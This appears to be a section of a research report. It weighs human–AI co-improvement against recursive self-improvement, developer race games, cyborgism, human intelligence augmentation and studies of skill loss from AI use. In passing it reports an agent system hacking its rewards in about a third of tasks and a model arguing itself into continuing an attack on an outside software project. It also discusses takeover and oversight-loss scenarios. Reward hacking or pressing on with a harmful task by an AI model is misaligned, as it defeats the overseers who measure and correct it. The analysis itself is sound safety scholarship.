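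Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, went further and had an agent improve itself. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent, tries each new version on a set of programming and machine-learning tasks, and keeps the versions that do better on data the agent never sees. In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat one that people at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, it hacked its rewards in 32% of cases, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

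This is a problem for the claim that AI needs people to improve quickly, but comparing eight days with two years overstates the AI's advantage. The human-built agent proposed the rewrites, so the eight days of rewriting built on the two years of human work. People also picked the tasks, the budget and the rule for keeping a rewrite. AIDE² rewrote only the code around the agents' language models, which never changed.

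For such a process to accelerate, each improved agent would also have to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, over three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because there were so few runs.

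Neither Anthropic's project nor AIDE² included a team of people and agents working on the same task. In both, AI outperformed people, which Weston and Foerster can accept. But they need evidence that a person who joined those agents would have sped them up.

### Lossy self-improvement

Even if people add little to each project, self-improvement might slow down on its own. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued this in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. He accepts that AI will become central to its own development, but expects progress to be more linear than exponential because friction will use up much of the gain.

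One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. A model with a better score isn't always one that people find more useful. Each extra agent also contributes less, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas and a researcher who can direct four agents will struggle to think of 400 tasks a day. Lambert also expects people to keep arguing over who gets the computing power, which he considers a smaller source of friction. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* likewise questions the simplest account of the process, in which better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same computers and find still better algorithms.

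Later evidence is inconclusive. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where Lambert expected large gains, and AIDE² showed no clear sign of acceleration. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year.

Lambert's argument also gives Weston and Foerster only partial support. If the intuition of a few excellent researchers is the final bottleneck, an AI that makes better use of those researchers could be worth more than a thousand extra agents, but the same few people would also limit the speed of joint research.

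Whether joint research is faster depends largely on what kind of progress matters. Weston and Foerster want to find the next paradigm shift, and Lambert doubts that AI will produce it. Anthropic replies that such ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Anthropic is right, autonomous systems could get very far before the lack of human researchers held them back.

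### Training AI to collaborate

Weston and Foerster ask developers to spend effort on collaboration, so their argument also depends on that effort being more worthwhile than effort spent on autonomy. Li and colleagues come closest to testing this with AutoInteract, a method for training models to work with people. It turns a programming task that has automatic tests into a conversation. A simulated user, modelled on records of real people working with coding agents, gradually reveals the requirements, changes some of them and complains about bugs. The original tests then determine the model's reward.

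They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (4B and 27B) and compared AutoInteract with ordinary training on the same tasks stated in full. The scores are percentages of competitive programming problems solved. In the single-turn version the model gets the whole problem at once, and in the multi-turn version it has to piece the problem together from a conversation.

| Model | Extra training | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
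|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| 4B | Ordinary | 37.1 | 36.7 |
| 4B | AutoInteract | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| 27B | None | 60.9 | 37.2 |
| 27B | Ordinary | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| 27B | AutoInteract | 60.8 | 50.6 |

The larger model's results favour Weston and Foerster's argument. Ordinary training barely changed either score, whereas AutoInteract raised the conversation score by 13.4 points without lowering the other. The comparison isn't quite equal, because creating the conversations took additional computing. Still, the results suggest that developers have neglected a skill they could improve with fairly modest resources.

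The smaller model's results make it harder to tell whether the effort went into collaboration or autonomy. AutoInteract made that model better at solving problems alone, and ordinary training produced about two-thirds of the gain in conversation. A laboratory that wanted to replace its researchers could also use AutoInteract, since an agent that understands vague instructions needs less supervision.

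The training also did not clearly save users work. On SWE-Together, a set of 109 software tasks reconstructed from real sessions, AutoInteract raised the share of successful runs from 6.0% to 20.6% for the small model and from 34.9% to 38.5% for the large one. But user correction effort, which mainly counts how often the simulated user had to correct the model, also rose, from 3.78 to 6.58 for the small model and from 2.91 to 3.44 for the large one. Li and colleagues say the interaction took less effort from the user, but for the small model they compare 6.58 with the 6.73 measured after ordinary training, not with the untrained model's 3.78.

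More corrections aren't always bad, since a user may give up quickly on a hopeless model and stay to correct a promising one. Correction effort divided by the success rate, a rough measure of the effort behind each success, roughly halved for the small model (from 63 to 32) but rose slightly for the large one (from 8.3 to 8.9). All of these users were simulated and the tasks were in programming, so it is still unknown whether such training would help a real researcher choose a better experiment.

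### Competition between developers

If joint research really is faster, laboratories can make AI safer without sacrificing speed, and they will adopt the approach out of self-interest. Clark doubted that things would turn out so conveniently. He compared the paper to a scene in the television series *The Wire*, in which a rising crime boss tells a security guard, "You want it to be one way, but it's the other way." Six months later he co-wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which predicts a period in which AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. That is fairly close to what Weston and Foerster want, but the essay says full recursive self-improvement could end this period.

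Any advantage in speed may be just as temporary. A laboratory that adopts joint research because it is faster has the same reason to drop it once AI works faster alone. By then its systems will be more powerful and, according to the safety argument, human involvement will matter more than before. AI may soon reach the point where it works faster alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

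Once joint research is slower, developers have to agree to hold back. Conitzer models this as a game in which each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to each player. If the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so each player starts whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is less than the 0 they would get if neither started when *r* exceeds ½. When *r* is between ½ and 1, the game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players would prefer that neither started but each does better by starting.

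The damage from two systems may not add up, though, since the second can't add to the damage if the first wipes out humanity. The table gives one player's result in Conitzer's examples.

| *r* | Does damage add up? | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Yes | ½ | ¾ | −¼ | 0 |
| ¾ | Yes | −½ | ¼ | −¾ | 0 |
| 1½ | Yes | −2 | −½ | −1½ | 0 |
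| 1½ | No | −½ | −½ | −1½ | 0 |

In the bottom row, each player should hold back if they expect the other to hold back, but may as well start if they expect the other to start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer imagines two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by going without. He thinks people could get into this position by habit, having always used candles too small to start a fire.

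In a Stag Hunt, an agreement only needs to make developers confident that the others are holding back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that confidence doesn't make cheating less attractive, so the agreement also needs penalties. Anthropic writes as if it were in a Stag Hunt, because it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Conitzer's players can only start self-improvement or hold back, but joint research can be added to the model as a third option. Suppose it brings a player a benefit of 0.6 instead of 1, because it is slower, and does 0.5 damage to each player instead of 0.75. A player who switches from joint research to self-improvement gains 0.4 and suffers 0.25 more damage, a net gain of 0.15. If both switch, each gets −0.5 instead of −0.4. With these numbers, the players need an agreement to keep to joint research, and both would do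 better still by building neither system. If joint research were as fast as self-improvement, neither player would gain by switching.

An agreement to do only joint research would be hard to enforce. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, which is a problem even for a complete pause. Inspectors of joint research would also have to judge whether the people in a laboratory were directing the work or merely approving it.

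## How the proposal compares with cyborgism and human augmentation

Cyborgism and human augmentation are other plans for humans to become more capable along with AI. In cyborgism, researchers steer language models very closely and supply all the goals themselves. Human augmentation means raising human intellectual ability itself, through tools, brain–computer interfaces or biology. Weston and Foerster cite nothing on cyborgism or on biological or neural enhancement, so the comparison is this report's. They do cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses enhancing people at some length, but only as a work on self-improving AI.

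### Who becomes superintelligent

"Co-superintelligence" could refer to a more capable AI, a more capable human–AI team, or a more capable human. Suppose a researcher and an AI system together find a flaw in a training method. The AI has become more capable if it can now find the next such flaw by itself, the team has if they can find it only together, and the researcher has if she can find it without the AI.

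Weston and Foerster expect to end up with a superintelligent AI system, but their abstract describes co-superintelligence as something people and AI achieve as a team, through collaboration and "symbiosis". Other passages focus more on the person, saying that AI would augment "human cognition" and help people improve "their abilities and knowledge". Their definition, AI helping people to reach abilities beyond their current ones, fits both the team and the person because it leaves open whether people would keep those abilities without the AI.

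The safety argument requires researchers to notice when the AI goes wrong, so better team performance isn't enough. A researcher who can judge experiments only with the AI's help can't do this independently. She could ask a second AI, but its developers may have trained it in much the same way.

### Symbiosis before language models

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a similar partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. Licklider had tracked his own working time and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. He accepted that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, and thought the partnership might last ten years or five hundred. Weston and Foerster also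 expect AI to surpass humans, but in their proposal it helps choose the goals in the meantime.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated intellectual ability as a property of a system made up of a person, the language, tools and methods she uses, and her training in them. He demonstrated this by making a tool worse, tying a pencil to a brick and measuring how much more slowly people wrote. He also wanted the developers of new tools to be their first users, so that each improvement would help with the next, which is roughly how co-improvement is meant to work.

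Engelbart's view is the best defence of attributing superintelligence to the team. Nobody tests astronomers without their telescopes. But an astronomer has to be able to tell a new moon from a speck of dust on the lens, and an AI, unlike a telescope, can argue that its mistakes are correct. People in joint research need to be able to recognise the AI's mistakes, even if they can't do everything it does.

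### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, NicholasKees and janus expect that a powerful autonomous agent will eventually take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. They want to get as much alignment research as possible out of language models before then, without helping anyone build such an agent.

They use base models, which are trained only to predict the next piece of text, not to act as assistants. They call these models simulators, because a base model can continue any kind of document in any character's voice but has no lasting goals of its own. Base models also lose track of context, drift from reality and produce very different text on each attempt. Most developers regard these traits as flaws. NicholasKees and janus argue that correcting them amounts to building an agent, and that a person can instead supply what is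 missing, which makes the flaws useful. A model that keeps no context can approach a problem afresh, and erratic output suits a researcher who needs one very good idea and can discard the rest.

Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that janus built. The model writes several continuations of a text, the user picks one, and the model writes several more from there, so the text branches into a tree. A researcher who wanted to know how an AI might deceive its overseers could begin with a fictional inspector's report, ask for ten continuations, discard eight that repeat familiar ideas and follow the other two. She would decide the direction of the text, though she might write almost none of it herself. The largest tree janus made came to about 10,000 pages.

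janus admits that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had given little direct help with alignment research. The main benefit was a better understanding of language models. For example, janus wrote in 2020 about why models do better when they reason step by step, two years before this was widely recognised. This is one user's testimony, but it describes knowledge that stayed with the person after the session ended.

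Cyborgism and co-improvement differ on most practical choices:

| | Cyborgism | Co-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | The person alone | People and AI jointly |
| Kind of model | Base models used as simulators | Agents trained to do research with people |
| Research to speed up | Alignment, and as little else as possible | AI research as a whole, including alignment |
| Sharing of results | Soft barriers to adoption, then closed tools if the risks require it | Open publication, with exceptions for harmful results |

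NicholasKees and janus would probably see Weston and Foerster's AI collaborator as the kind of automated research assistant they want to avoid. Training a model to choose problems and plan experiments would supply much of what base models lack. NicholasKees and janus also warn that even when a person provides all the direction, developers will be tempted to record that person's choices and train a model to make them. Weston and Foerster's plan includes this kind of training, since they propose to build training data for research collaboration.

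Developers have built capable agents since 2023 anyway, so a researcher who uses only base models gives up a lot of help and does little to delay agents. But NicholasKees and janus had a second reason to avoid agents: an agent's hidden preferences could steer the joint thinking. This worry looks better founded now. When Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way to continuing an attack on an outside software project, its bad arguments all favoured finishing the task. A base model makes plenty of mistakes, but they are less likely to all favour a single goal.

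NicholasKees and janus list three ways their plan could fail. It might not speed up alignment research by much, its users might build agents by accident, or other researchers might use the same tools to make AI more capable. They worry most about the last. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations, restricting access to the tools and abandoning a line of work if it becomes too risky. Weston and Foerster have less reason for secrecy, since they want AI research in general to go faster.

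Several replies to the post also apply to co-improvement. One commenter, citing Amdahl's law, expected cyborgism to speed up research by less than 50% and thought agents would be more effective because the person is the slow step. Another agreed that agents would eventually be more effective, but saw this as a reason to keep people in the loop for as long as possible.

Another commenter objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg she is part of. NicholasKees and janus say the person is the only one steering. But someone who picks from ten continuations chooses among options the model produced. She has more influence than a person who only approves or rejects a finished plan, and less than one who wrote the plan.

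Such close collaboration could also harm the person. A commenter, Flipnash, recalled losing the boundary between personal thoughts and generated text, and warned others to get enough sleep. janus agreed with the warning and told another commenter that only psychologically healthy or resilient people should become cyborgs. Weston and Foerster do not discuss what years of close work with an AI might do to a researcher.

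### Smarter people before stronger AI

Cyborgism takes human brains as they are, while TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, also on LessWrong, considers how to make people more intelligent. TsviBT believes that nobody alive can work out how to create artificial general intelligence safely, and wants to create many people whose problem-solving ability is seven standard deviations above average, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. They would then solve the philosophical problems that have to be solved before anyone builds such an AI. The safety argument is that people should become wiser before they make an irreversible decision.

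TsviBT's preferred method is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, which TsviBT rounds down to a third. Raising the genetic score by ten standard deviations would then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

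That is only about half of the seven standard deviations, so the rest would have to come from better scores, stronger selection or exceptional parents. The calculation also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Nobody yet knows how to put such a cell into the right state for healthy development, which TsviBT considers the main bottleneck. TsviBT also concedes that the baby can't consent.

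One objection to augmentation is that it would take too long. A baby born in 2028 would be twenty in 2048, while a laboratory could start joint research now. TsviBT replies that there is probably enough time, and that delaying AI helps only if people have a way out of the problem when the delay ends. This is a good reason to pair a long pause with augmentation, but without a pause the children may grow up too late to help.

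Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered this but thought enhancement could still help on balance, because learning to control AI depends heavily on foresight, while building it relies more on trial and error. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), TsviBT also expects enhancement to reduce the risk from AI, but asks for counterarguments.

Brain implants could help adults, so they might work sooner. TsviBT doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would do much for creative thinking, because programmers don't know which computations would be useful to a brain. Connecting distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, seems more promising. But TsviBT estimates that a major effect within one brain would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand and kill more neurons than they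 record. TsviBT also answers "no" to language models, without explanation.

Another plan combines augmentation with something close to co-improvement. The Intellectualist (2026) reports in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* that Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, announced a resignation on 4 December 2026 and intends to work full-time on what McCoy calls Coevolution. In the statement, which Huffman (2026) quotes in *Coevolution*, McCoy considers permanent rule by benevolent machines more likely than mass extinction. McCoy wants developers to pace progress on the most advanced models while people use neurotechnology to become smarter, so that they can make a better-informed decision about recursive self-improvement. Today's AI would help with this, which partly answers the objection about time.

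McCoy writes that "we must grow together," and Weston and Foerster would agree. But McCoy wants human enhancement to come before the decision on recursive self-improvement, while Weston and Foerster set no such order. They also promise faster progress, whereas McCoy thinks the voluntary slowdowns so far are not enough. Huffman, a software engineer, doubts that anyone could enforce guardrails on the plan. He can imagine wanting a mathematics coprocessor connected to his brain, but refuses an internet connection.

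Communicating faster with AI is different from having a better brain. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), Naomi Bashkansky describes moving to Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain activity into text without surgery. She imagines wearing a headband in 2027 while looking at an AI agent's plots, and her vague confusion about the labels becomes an instruction to fix them. Later, she briefly thinks about a lunch appointment, and the agent updates a plot for it without being asked. The team works faster in this scenario, but Bashkansky's own abilities stay the same.

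### Whether people improve too

If joint research makes people themselves more capable, they should be better at some tasks after they stop using the AI. Researchers have tested this with ordinary AI assistants, and most results so far are discouraging.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 experienced Python programmers learn Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and did clearly worse on the quiz. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill they would most need to catch an AI's mistakes.

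*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some with a GPT-5 assistant that the researchers later removed without warning. People solved more of the fraction problems while they had the assistant. The table compares how each group performed afterwards without AI. The quiz averages come from Anthropic's summary of Shen and Tamkin's study.

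| Experiment | People analysed | Score of those who had no AI | Score of those who had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming quiz | 52 | 67% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 305 | 74% | 57% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 585 | 77% | 71% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 89% | 76% |

The first fractions result probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this screen by copying its answers. The second experiment screened everyone with a test before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI also gave up more often, skipping 8% of the final questions compared with 1% in the other group.

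How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's study, seven programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who let it write all the code averaged 39%. These people chose how to use the AI, so the careful users may simply have been more motivated to learn. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which unrestricted AI lowered high-school students' later math scores, while a version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm.

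Not every study finds a loss. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people who had used AI did no worse once they lost access to it, and less educated participants did slightly better. The follow-up came immediately and didn't require the same skills, so it is weak evidence of learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with.

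These experiments with adults were all short, so they can't show whether skills decline over years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a longer but less rigorous study of several colonoscopy centres. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain part or all of the drop.

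The best evidence for Weston and Foerster's hope is a survey, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), which asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they could not do before. About 37% described such work. Some had learned new skills with AI and had also written down their own unspoken knowledge to guide it, so each helped the other, much as in co-improvement. But the developers were judging themselves, and such judgements need an independent check, because in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz AI made people more confident and less accurate. New work done with AI also shows only what the developer and the AI can do together.

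None of these studies followed researchers who worked for months with an AI trained to collaborate. Weston and Foerster could therefore argue that the harm comes from assistants designed to give answers, and that a good collaborator would leave people some of the hard thinking. But they propose benchmarks only for the AI's research collaboration skills. Even AutoInteract, the training method from Weston's group, uses simulated users rather than people who could learn from the interaction.

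A laboratory could test how working with AI affects researchers' own skills. After a joint project, it could ask them to diagnose a set of faulty experiments without AI, and compare their results with those of colleagues who had done similar work without it. If they did worse, the human–AI team might still be producing better research, but its human members might have become less able to tell when the AI was wrong.
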